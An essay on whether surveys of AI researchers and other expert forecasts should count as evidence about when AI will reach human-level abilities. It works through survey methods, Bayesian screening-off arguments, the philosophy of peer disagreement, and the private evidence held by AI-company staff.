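# Is Expert Opinion Evidence About AI Timelines, or Only a Report of Beliefs?

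## The question and the forecasts it concerns

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each year. Researchers have surveyed specialists about such dates since at least 2009. The answers attract attention because the date determines how long governments, firms and the public have to prepare. A survey can show that many specialists expect machines to match human workers by some year. The question is whether their belief gives anyone else a reason to expect the same.

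Suppose a reader has studied the benchmark trends herself. She has followed the measurements of METR, an organisation that tracks the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length has grown exponentially, and she has settled on an even chance that AI will be able to do most knowledge work by 2034. Then she reads Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the newest large survey of AI researchers. Their combined answers do not reach an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task until 2042. Should the survey change her estimate?

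Forecasters have to decide whether to treat expert opinion as evidence. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The argument rests largely on METR's graph and similar trends. But the writer keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly because some smart people, including the team behind the idea of AI as a "normal technology", seem to think such dates possible. The writer already knows their arguments, so it is not obvious whether this small concession to their opinions is good reasoning or mere politeness.

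### When a report is evidence

The word "evidence" has a standard definition in terms of probability. Let H be a hypothesis, K everything a person already knows, and E something she now learns. E is evidence for H, given K, if learning E should raise her probability for H:

P(H | E, K) > P(H | K)

If the probability should fall, E is evidence against H. Bayes' theorem shows how far it should move:

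new odds on H = old odds on H × P(E | H, K) / P(E | not-H, K)

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader gives a 70% chance to H, the claim that machines will outdo people at every task by 2042. She thinks there is a 50% chance that researchers would name a date as late as 2042 if H is true, and a 75% chance if H is false. The ratio is then two thirds, so her odds drop from 7:3 to 14:9 and her probability falls to about 61%. If she thought the researchers equally likely to name a date that late either way, the ratio would be 1 and her probability should stay at 70%.

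Much therefore depends on K, including what she expected the researchers to say. If she knew that the previous survey gave 2047 and assumed that the next would give the same, then she learns from the 2042 result that the researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. Her own estimate was already earlier than 2042, but she could reasonably move it earlier still, away from the researchers' date.

On this definition, something can be both a report and evidence. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees is a report of where the mercury stands. It is also evidence about the air, because the mercury would probably stand lower if the air were cooler. A thermometer stuck at 30 gives the same reading but no evidence, and a working one gives hardly any to someone who has just read a better thermometer beside it. A survey that only reports beliefs can therefore still be evidence. That depends on whether the beliefs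 would have been different had the truth been different, and on whether the person consulting the survey has already taken account of whatever makes the beliefs depend on the truth.

Warm air raises the mercury in a thermometer, but an event in 2042 cannot affect anyone's opinion in 2024. If expert opinion tracks the date of that event at all, it does so because both depend on the current state of the technology, the money and computing power behind it, and the difficulties researchers run into. A reader who knows those things as well as the experts do may learn nothing more from their conclusions.

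In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports two earlier surveys in the same series, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call researchers' predictions "one important source of evidence". They reason that researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses because they are familiar with the technology and its past. They also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that the predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. Both remarks can be correct, since unreliable predictions can still carry some information, but they don't settle what the reader with the benchmark charts should do.

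### Three questions in place of one

Whether expert opinion is evidence about AI timelines depends on who is asking and on whether they are considering one opinion or many. The issue is easier to address as three separate questions.

- Is an expert's opinion evidence for someone who lacks the expert's grounds?
- Is it still evidence for someone who has those grounds, or do they screen it off, so that the opinion tells her nothing more about the date once she knows them?
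- Does the opinion of a group tell us more than the opinion of one member?

Expert opinion can be evidence for the uninformed listener even if it is not evidence for the informed one. Most people who consult a doctor learn something from the diagnosis, but a colleague who has examined the same patient and read the same scans may learn much less. The question about groups applies to both listeners, because a thousand researchers who formed their views from the same papers and charts do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence, and may provide something closer to one.

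Four terms distinguish these cases. First-order evidence is data and arguments that bear on the date itself, such as METR's trend. Higher-order evidence is evidence about what the first-order evidence supports, or about how well someone has judged it, such as the fact that a careful researcher drew a later date from the same trend. Shared evidence is the data and arguments available to all the experts in a group. Private evidence is information that an expert has and the person consulting her lacks, such as results from a model her company has not released.

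### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the largest series of surveys. Its lead has conducted the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and recalls in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the first became the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). It found e-mail addresses for 92% of them and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

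Respondents do not all see the same questions. In 2023, 1,714 of them gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for the full automation of labour (FAOL), defined as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them. Both also exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents to the HLMI question are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

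The headline year comes out of a calculation. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years, while the other half receive the years and fill in the probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, so that every respondent i has a function Fᵢ(t) for the probability of arrival by year t. They then average the curves and look for the year in which the average reaches one half:

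(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n = 0.5

In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. This is not the typical respondent's date, and it may not be any respondent's date. The average would also be 50% if half the sample were 90% confident of HLMI by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%. Other ways of summarising forecasts can produce very different years. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups a similar question for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). The median year that respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and the few who chose very distant years put the mean four decades after the median.

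AI Impacts sent the latest wave to 19,874 addresses in December 2024. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 for analysis after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the sample comes. These researchers are the people most likely to hold private evidence. The results also appeared only in September 2026, some 21 months after the respondents had answered. A reader that autumn had seen nearly two years of AI progress that the respondents had not, so she may have had better first-order evidence than they did when they answered.

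The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, instead puts new questions every month to a standing group of experts from several fields, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. LEAP also questions members of the public and several dozen superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The superforecasters are included for their general skill at prediction, though it has not obviously helped on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had.

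Open platforms do not select their forecasters. On Metaculus, the best known, anyone can register, enter a probability or a date, and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a community forecast that, unlike a survey, is always current, but visitors know little about who contributed to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds the complaint that such platforms cover only a small set of general-interest questions, and that the rules for deciding the outcome may not match what visitors want to know.

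### The latest dates

The table gives the most recent survey results as of late 2026. Metaculus has no row because its forecast has no fieldwork period.

| Survey | Milestone | Headline date | Fieldwork | Published | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 in the whole survey |
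| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | FAOL: every occupation fully automatable | 2098 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 in the whole survey |
| LEAP Wave 8, from the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters |
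| Cybernews, from Playtech | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | Middle answer: in three to five years | 1 to 9 October 2026 | Late 2026 | 103 |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the day of publication. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term without a fixed meaning. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when its members would agree that AGI exists, rather than dating AGI directly. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100,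 and the year in which they will agree if they ever do. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it is earlier than the date at which the panel's answers imply an even chance overall. Someone who held both median answers would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of such agreement by 2050. Her overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which happens between 2050 and 2065 on the panel's figures. A forecast of what panellists will agree on is also easy to misreport. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded one result after criticism from readers, having first presented it as a plain probability. The corrected version gave the average expert's forecast of the share of panellists who would find a "rapid progress" scenario the closest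 match to reality in 2030.

The Cybernews poll is the newest of the three surveys and the weakest, a small online poll by a news site. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of its respondents think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. The median response is therefore three to five years, whereas most LEAP experts place AGI decades ahead. The Cybernews poll's looser definition probably explains much of the difference, though the polls also reached different people.

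The dates in the table are therefore not directly comparable, and differences in definition do not explain their order. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people. HLMI is harder to achieve in those respects, but its date is eight years earlier. Within the AI Impacts survey, the date for FAOL is 56 years later than the date for HLMI, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in all three earlier waves and do not know what causes it, though the wording of the questions may contribute. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which answer is reported. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, summarises them by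 medians, and arrives at 2073 instead of the familiar 2047.

Individual forecasters also differ in what they are forecasting. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, whereas the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a date for an automated coder that could take over programming at an AI company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and says that people in the wider debate are talking about different things. Similarly, the reader with the benchmark charts gave 2034 for most knowledge work, while the survey gave 2042 for every task. One person could hold both dates without contradiction if she expects machines to need another eight years for tasks such as wiring houses and performing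 surgery.

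## Whether knowing the arguments makes the opinion redundant

Suppose an expert thinks machines will probably be able to do most knowledge work by 2035, and a reader forecasting the same thing has understood his explanation. It is not obvious that his opinion should still change her forecast, since she may already have taken account of everything it is based on.

### The argument from screening off

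*Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes a well-known case for ignoring the "probably". It begins with two pairs of speakers. In the first pair, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenager with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Their listener, Arthur, gives Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. In the second, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie supports his with several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives the claims 90% and 10%.

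Expertise and argument look interchangeable until Arthur asks Barry and Charles for their arguments, which are equally good, and David and Ernie for their credentials, which are the same. Barry's lead over Charles then almost disappears, but David keeps his lead over Ernie. A listener who knows the speaker's credentials therefore still has reason to ask for the argument, but has little reason to ask for credentials after fully understanding the argument.

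Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with ordinary probability. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore give a 9% chance to a slippery pavement. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should give 90%, and should stay at 90% on learning that it is also night. Night affects the pavement only by way of the sprinkler. In general, C screens off B from A if B bears on A but tells us nothing more about A once we know C:

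P(A | B) ≠ P(A), but P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

For experts, the essay draws the same kind of chain, in which each arrow stands for an influence:

truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe the claims. A listener who knows only what the expert believes can reason backwards, from the belief to the probable existence of a good argument and from there to the truth. A listener who knows the argument is already at the middle of the chain, and the belief takes her no further:

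P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation follows from the diagram, provided that the listener really knows the middle term. It therefore depends on three assumptions.

- She has the whole argument, with every inferential step and all the support the expert relied on. In the essay, Ernie assures Arthur that nobody could get a better explanation out of him.
- She can judge how good the argument is. To a listener without the technical knowledge, the steps are "just impressive noises", and she can trust them only as far as she trusts the speaker.
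- Nothing except the argument connects the truth to the expert's belief.

A forecast needs a slightly different diagram, because only the present state of the technology connects the date with today's arguments:

date ← present state of the technology → argument → expert belief

The equation still holds because the argument still blocks the only path between the date and the belief. It fails if the expert also has direct knowledge of the state of the technology, for instance from unpublished results, because that adds an arrow from the technology to his belief that bypasses the argument he gives.

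Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener cannot make up for what a weaker authority missed by studying the evidence he did consider. Judging the strength of an inferential step may also require intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than from himself. He thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs this advantage, and mentions that he has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

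That example suits his case because anyone competent can check a line of algebra. The essay gives no reason to think the advantage is just as small where checking is harder.

### The argument in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on the reader's ability to judge the arguments. Let H be the claim that machines will be able to do most knowledge work by 2035, and suppose the reader initially gives H a probability of 0.30. The published case for H is either strong or weak. It is strong with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. The expert, who has studied the case, endorses H with probability 0.9 if the case is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

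If the reader hears only his yes, she has to allow for both kinds of case:

P(yes | H) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

P(yes | not-H) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The likelihood ratio is 0.76 / 0.41, or about 1.85, which raises her probability from 0.30 to 0.44. If she instead examines the case and sees that it is strong, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, and her probability rises to 0.53. The expert's yes then adds nothing, because he says yes to 90% of strong cases whether or not H is true, which makes the ratio for his answer 1. If she multiplied her odds by both 1.85 and 2.67, she would reach 0.68, but she would be counting the strength of the case twice, once directly and once through the expert's answer.

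Now suppose she can misjudge the case. She calls it strong with probability 0.75 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and her mistakes are independent of the expert's.

| What the reader knows | Her probability for H |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| The expert says yes | 0.44 |
| The case is strong | 0.53 |
| The case is strong and the expert says yes | 0.53 |
| The case looks strong to her | 0.41 |
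| The case looks strong to her and the expert says yes | 0.50 |
| The case looks strong to her and the expert says no | 0.21 |
| The case looks weak to her and the expert says yes | 0.34 |

The opinion counts again, because it helps her check whether she judged the case correctly. When the case looks strong to her, she should think it 71% likely to be strong, and the expert's yes raises that to 92%. Her probability for H would be 0.53 if she were certain the case was strong and 0.11 if she were certain it was weak, so it must lie between the two. No number of such experts could raise it above 0.53, because they can only tell her that the case is strong.

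His yes raises her probability by about nine percentage points after she has read the case, compared with fourteen if she had not read it. Reading the case has made his opinion less informative to her, but far from redundant. A no would matter more, lowering her probability from 0.41 to 0.21. Because he is a better judge of the case than she is, his yes should leave her above her starting point of 0.30 even when the case looks weak to her.

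### Whether a judgment adds to its grounds

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in terms of counting evidence. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, a draft dated April 2010, Brian Weatherson imagines a rational person who judges that p is true on the basis of some evidence E. J is the fact that she made this judgment. Weatherson asks how many pieces of evidence for p she now has. She may have two, E and J. She may have only E, which already includes any force J has, or only J, which includes any force E has.

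Each answer has something in its favour. An outsider who knew that she was rational and well informed would treat her judgment, J, as evidence, so it seems that she should count it too. But she based J on her evidence, E, so counting both looks like double counting. Yet she can hardly ignore E, since people should not ignore evidence they have. Counting only one of the two would avoid the double counting. If E screens off J, so that only E counts, the result is close to Yudkowsky's position. If J screens off E, a reader who knew what a competent expert had concluded from the benchmark charts would have no further use for the charts.

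Weatherson gives an analogy that makes it tempting to think that judgments screen off evidence, though the idea may sound perverse. Detectives look for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime. Once they know she was there, they learn nothing more about her guilt from the fingerprints. Perhaps people likewise collect evidence to reach judgments, and can set it aside once they have reached them.

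Weatherson rejects the idea for several reasons, one of which involves a doctor called Helen. She has been on duty for 12 hours, and doctors in the story tend to be too cautious by that point. She concludes that a patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a drug, but the symptoms have other realistic explanations. Tests could rule these out, and the drug would do harm if one of them were correct. If Helen's judgment replaced the medical evidence, she should reason that tired doctors are too cautious, become more confident in her conclusion, and prescribe the drug without testing. Weatherson thinks this would be terrible medicine. However, the example is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what Helen should do rather than what she should believe. Weatherson himself argues, about a similar case, that a doctor's duty of care can require more caution than her beliefs would suggest, and a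 defender of the opposing view could say the same about Helen.

His regress argument is stronger. Suppose J replaces E as the person's evidence. She can now make a new judgment from J, and by the same principle the fact that she has made it should replace J. A third judgment then replaces the second, and so on, until later judgments have screened off all her evidence.

A defender might stop the regress after one step, by letting J replace E but letting nothing replace J. Weatherson sees no reason to stop there instead of at the evidence itself. In one example, everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says there are four pieces of fruit and another says five, while two onlookers disagree about how those two people should respond to each other. It would be strange to tell the person who said four to revise an obviously correct answer, but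 to let the onlookers keep their views on a difficult question of philosophy.

Alternatively, the defender might say that the regress does no harm, because a rational person makes only those judgments that she would still endorse after learning that she had made them. Weatherson replies with a baseball forecaster who knows that she is slightly overconfident. When she gives a probability of x, the rational probability is

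y = x + sin(2πx) / 50

If she says 0.75, the formula gives 0.73. If she then adopts 0.73 as her judgment, the formula applies again and gives 0.71, and each correction brings her closer to 0.5. The correction leaves only 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. But a forecaster who knows that the home team is much stronger should be able to settle on a probability between 0.5 and 1, so the requirement must be wrong.

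These arguments count against throwing away the charts because one has the experts' verdict. They do not show that the evidence makes the judgment redundant, since both may count. In a footnote to *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) endorses the view that evidence screens off the judgments people base on it. That view fits the reader in the example who sees for certain that the case is strong. For the fallible reader, the case as it looks to her and the expert's answer both count, but less than they would if they were unrelated. Multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would take her to 0.56, above the limit of 0.53, while the correct calculation takes her to 0.50.

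### When the reader and the expert disagree

The reader is more likely to notice an expert who disagrees with her than one who agrees, and philosophers have written more about disagreement. They usually discuss "peers", meaning people who have the same evidence and are about equally good at assessing it. On the equal weight view, a person who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. In the simplest version, they split the difference, so if the reader gives 70% to a milestone by some year and a peer gives 50%, both should move to 60%.

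The view is attractive because it treats people like measuring instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers show 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner has a reason to prefer their own. Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* quotes at length the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that favouring oneself leads to absurdity. Suppose that whenever you and a friend disagreed, you were 70% confident that your friend was wrong. After many disagreements you would conclude that you had the better record, without ever checking who was right. Elga therefore holds that your confidence in your own answer should be what you would have thought appropriate before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement.

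Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves the original evidence with no role. In one of his cases, two peers give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their shared evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view both should move to 0.5, although one had assessed the evidence correctly and the other had made a serious mistake. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3 but the peers have arrived at 0.7 and 0.9. After comparing notes they converge on 0.8 and now count as reasonable, even though each has learned only that someone else made a similar mistake.

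Weatherson connects this objection to screening. If one person judges on good evidence that p, and her peer judges the opposite, their judgments may cancel out, but the evidence for p remains. The two sides balance only if her judgment screens off the evidence behind it. The equal weight view therefore seems to require the principle that Weatherson attacks with his regress argument.

The equal weight view also has a problem when people disagree about the view itself. Weatherson imagines a baseball fan, Apollo, who gives a 0.7 chance that a player will take part, while his friend gives 0.3. Apollo accepts the equal weight view and moves to 0.5. But competent philosophers disagree about the view, so by its own standard he should be only half confident in it, which would put him at 0.6, halfway between 0.5 and his original 0.7. The view's opponents reject that compromise too, so he has to compromise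 again, and his confidence in the view shrinks towards zero. Weatherson, who first published the argument in 2007, now regards it as an objection to one motivation for the view, not to the view itself.

Kelly still thinks people should give weight to their peers' opinions, as in the case of a mathematician who has a sound proof of a conjecture. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently judges it unsound. Although she is right, it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes and has no independent way to tell who has made one this time.

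Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that what someone should believe depends on both the original evidence and how other people have responded to it, and neither always outweighs the other. If friends are splitting a restaurant bill and one of them says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, his opinion counts for almost nothing against the arithmetic. But if many reliable people independently reach the same verdict on slight evidence, their opinions may count for almost everything.

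Kelly had changed his mind about this. In 2005 he argued that a peer's opinion is evidence about what the shared evidence supports, but doubted that it bears on the disputed question for someone who already has that evidence, mainly because of the danger of double counting. In a footnote to the later paper he gives up this position, because someone who has reason to doubt her reading of the evidence usually has reason to doubt her conclusion as well. Many philosophers hold the later view. In the abstract of a draft of *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, Lasonen-Aarnio attributes to "a lot of epistemologists" the view that the beliefs of someone who shares my evidence can tell me about the world as well as about my evidence.

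The worked example supports Kelly's later view. The reader who is certain that the case is strong can disregard the expert, but a reader who could be wrong about that should halve her probability when he says no, even if she has judged the case correctly. The example does not support splitting the difference as a general rule, because how far she should move depends on how often each of them misjudges a case and on how much the strength of the case reveals about H.

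Kelly's view is harder to put into practice than Elga's, because it favours whoever has assessed the evidence correctly, and both parties think they have. Kelly replies that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is usually better justified than someone who only thinks she does, even if the two feel equally sure. This may be true, but it is little help to two people who disagree about AI in 2035. Diners who disagree about a bill can redo the sum, but forecasters who recheck their reasoning may still disagree about how far a trend will continue, and they have no quick way to find out who is right.

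Looking for a general rule may be a mistake. Kelly counts Richard Feldman among the supporters of equal weight, but Feldman (2009), in *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement*, argues that the only true general principle about disagreement is that people should believe what their evidence supports.

### When the reader does not know the argument

Unlike Kelly's peers, a reader who sees only a forecast has to treat the expert's opinion as a sign that there is some evidence behind it. Feldman's slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence", from *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), suggests that she may do so. In his example, one detective has evidence against Lefty and another has equally good evidence against Righty. Once each learns what kind of evidence the other has, both should suspend judgment, even before they exchange files.

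The slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" is not true without qualification. Branden Fitelson, in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, takes it to mean that if E supports the claim that someone has evidence for p, then E supports p. His counterexample uses a card drawn at random from a standard pack. Suppose a friend has looked at the card, and I learn only that it is black. The chance that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, so I have some evidence that my friend knows it is the ace of spades, which would prove that it is an ace. But the chance that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13 (4 in 52 before, 2 in 26 now), because learning that the card is black makes the black aces more likely but rules out the red ones.

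One response is to distinguish evidence that a person has a particular piece of evidence from evidence that she has some evidence or other. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, credits Tal and Comesaña with stressing a distinction of this kind. The colour of the card makes it more likely that my friend has one particular proof that it is an ace, but the chance that she has any such proof stays at 1 in 13.

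The exchange that followed has not produced an agreed principle. Comesaña and Tal (2015), in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, argue that existing attacks miss the most important version of the slogan, but they find new counterexamples to that version and propose a replacement. Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, credits them with also showing that the version Feldman endorses escapes Fitelson's examples only because it is trivially true, but he rejects their replacement. McCutcheon thinks Moretti's objection to the replacement fails, but offers another that he believes succeeds.

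The reader does not need a principle that covers every case, because screening off is enough for hers. Let E₁ be the expert's yes and E₂ the fact that the case is strong. Suppose that E₁ makes E₂ more likely, that E₂ makes H more likely, and that E₁ tells us nothing more about H once we know whether E₂ is true. Then

P(H | E₁) = P(H | E₂) × P(E₂ | E₁) + P(H | not-E₂) × P(not-E₂ | E₁)

The yes gives more weight to the larger of the two probabilities for H, so it must raise the total, which is why the reader moved from 0.30 to 0.44. The condition fails in the card example. If we know that the card is not the ace of spades, its colour still matters, because 3 of the 51 remaining cards are aces but only 1 of the 25 remaining black cards is.

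Yudkowsky's diagram therefore supports treating expert opinion as evidence, but only for people who do not fully know the argument behind it. If an expert's belief depends on the truth only through the argument, someone who fully knows the argument learns nothing more about the truth from the belief. The same reasoning can justify much of our ordinary trust in what others tell us. *Evidence of Evidence and Testimonial Reductionism* (2012) defends the idea that listeners usually have independent grounds for believing a speaker, namely evidence about the speaker's evidence.

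### Where the assumptions fail for AI forecasts

A typical reader of AI forecasts does not know all the reasoning behind them. The AI Impacts date is an average of many respondents' forecasts, so it does not rest on a single argument. The reader may know METR's trend thoroughly, but she cannot tell how many respondents relied on it or what else they considered. Knowing the trend makes their forecasts redundant only to the extent that they derived them from it. She can examine the reasoning more fully when a forecaster publishes a complete model, because she can change the inputs and see which ones determine the date.

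She can check whether the length of the tasks AI systems complete has grown exponentially. But her date of 2034 depends on whether success at long software tasks means that machines will soon manage most other knowledge work, which is much harder to judge. Experts may judge this better because of skills they cannot put into words. If so, she should give their opinions considerable weight even after reading everything they have published; otherwise, she can give them very little. For instance, if the expert in the worked example said yes to 60% of strong cases and 50% of weak ones, his yes would raise the fallible reader's probability only from 0.41 to 0.43.

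The assumption that an expert's opinion adds no evidence beyond the published arguments fails most clearly for staff at AI companies. They have private evidence, so a reader who already knows those arguments could still learn something from their opinions.

The survey's age, however, makes its respondents' opinion less useful to the reader. Even if they judged the evidence of December 2024 perfectly, she can't tell from their answers how they would have interpreted the progress made since. Their date of 2042 can still give her reason to suspect that she is generalizing too quickly from software to other kinds of work.

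## What an opinion can add to the published arguments

Even a reader who has mastered every published argument may lack an expert's private evidence or tacit skill, meaning an ability to judge the subject that the expert cannot put into words. The expert may also make fewer mistakes than the reader with evidence they both have, which would make the expert's opinion higher-order evidence for the reader. Any of these advantages would make the expert's forecast worth hearing, but each advantage can disappear.

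### Relying on someone whose reasons one cannot check

The classic defence of such reliance is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argues that if a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, she has good reasons to believe it herself, even if she could never understand the expert's reasons. Thinking for herself would often be less rational, because she would do it badly. Experts depend on one another in the same way. One example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone.

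Hardwig adds that the layperson's good reasons are not evidence for p, because her learning that the expert believes p does not strengthen the case for p. He uses "evidence" to mean only what helps establish p itself. The probabilistic definition is broader, and under it, what she learned can be evidence.

The first step of the argument is hard to support for AI timelines. The physicists had carried out an experiment, and their readers had good reason to think so, but nobody has measured the date of HLMI. A reader can have excellent reasons to think that a researcher understands how models learn, but little reason to think he has good grounds for naming a year.

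Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. She can look at their arguments, how many other experts side with each, what qualified third parties say about them, their interests and biases, and their track records. She may be unable to judge the arguments directly, but she can notice if one expert answers objections while the other avoids them. Goldman thinks track records may be her best guide, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse.

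A reader cannot check a forecast for 2042 in time for the result to help her, but she can look into the forecaster's interests now. Those interests matter most when he claims to know something she doesn't.

### Private evidence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that develops it, from when people outside can use it. Between those times, the company's staff have evidence that outsiders lack. An employee might have watched an unreleased model finish a week's programming without help, while public charts cover only released models. The employee may also know of unpublished techniques that make training more efficient, which the review mentions as a reason outsiders find progress hard to forecast.

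Such evidence can do what a second opinion on the published case cannot. In the earlier worked example, a reader who was certain that the case was strong gave 0.53 to H, the claim that machines will be able to do most knowledge work by 2035, and no expert who knew only that case could move her. Now suppose that an employee has seen an unreleased model's results. With invented numbers again, the results are good with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false, whatever the strength of the published case. He says yes to H after 90% of good results and 20% of poor ones:

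P(yes | H) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

P(yes | not-H) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The likelihood ratio is about 1.51, which raises her probability from 0.53 to 0.63. If the company then publishes the results and they are good, she should move to 0.70, and his yes gives her no further evidence.

Private knowledge of a new model can become public quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. Someone who had tested one of those models in October would have lost much of their advantage by mid-December. Private evidence of failure probably lasts longer, because companies have little reason to announce a failed training run. An insider who has become more pessimistic may therefore know something that will never be published.

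A financial interest can cancel what private evidence adds to an opinion, even if no one publishes the evidence. Suppose the employee benefits when people expect rapid progress, and says yes after 99% of good results and 80% of poor ones. His yes then raises the reader's probability only from 0.53 to 0.55, but his no would lower it to 0.41, slightly below the 0.42 that would follow an impartial colleague's no.

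It is hard to know which answer serves an expert's interest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several put the risk of human extinction at 10% or more. Such a warning looks like an admission against interest, but investors can also take it as a sign that the product is powerful. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged suspicion of her own statements because the laboratory pays her. The interviewers approached people through their own contacts, and those who accepted were mostly people with something to say, many of them from safety teams, so their shared views don't show what insiders who stayed silent have seen.

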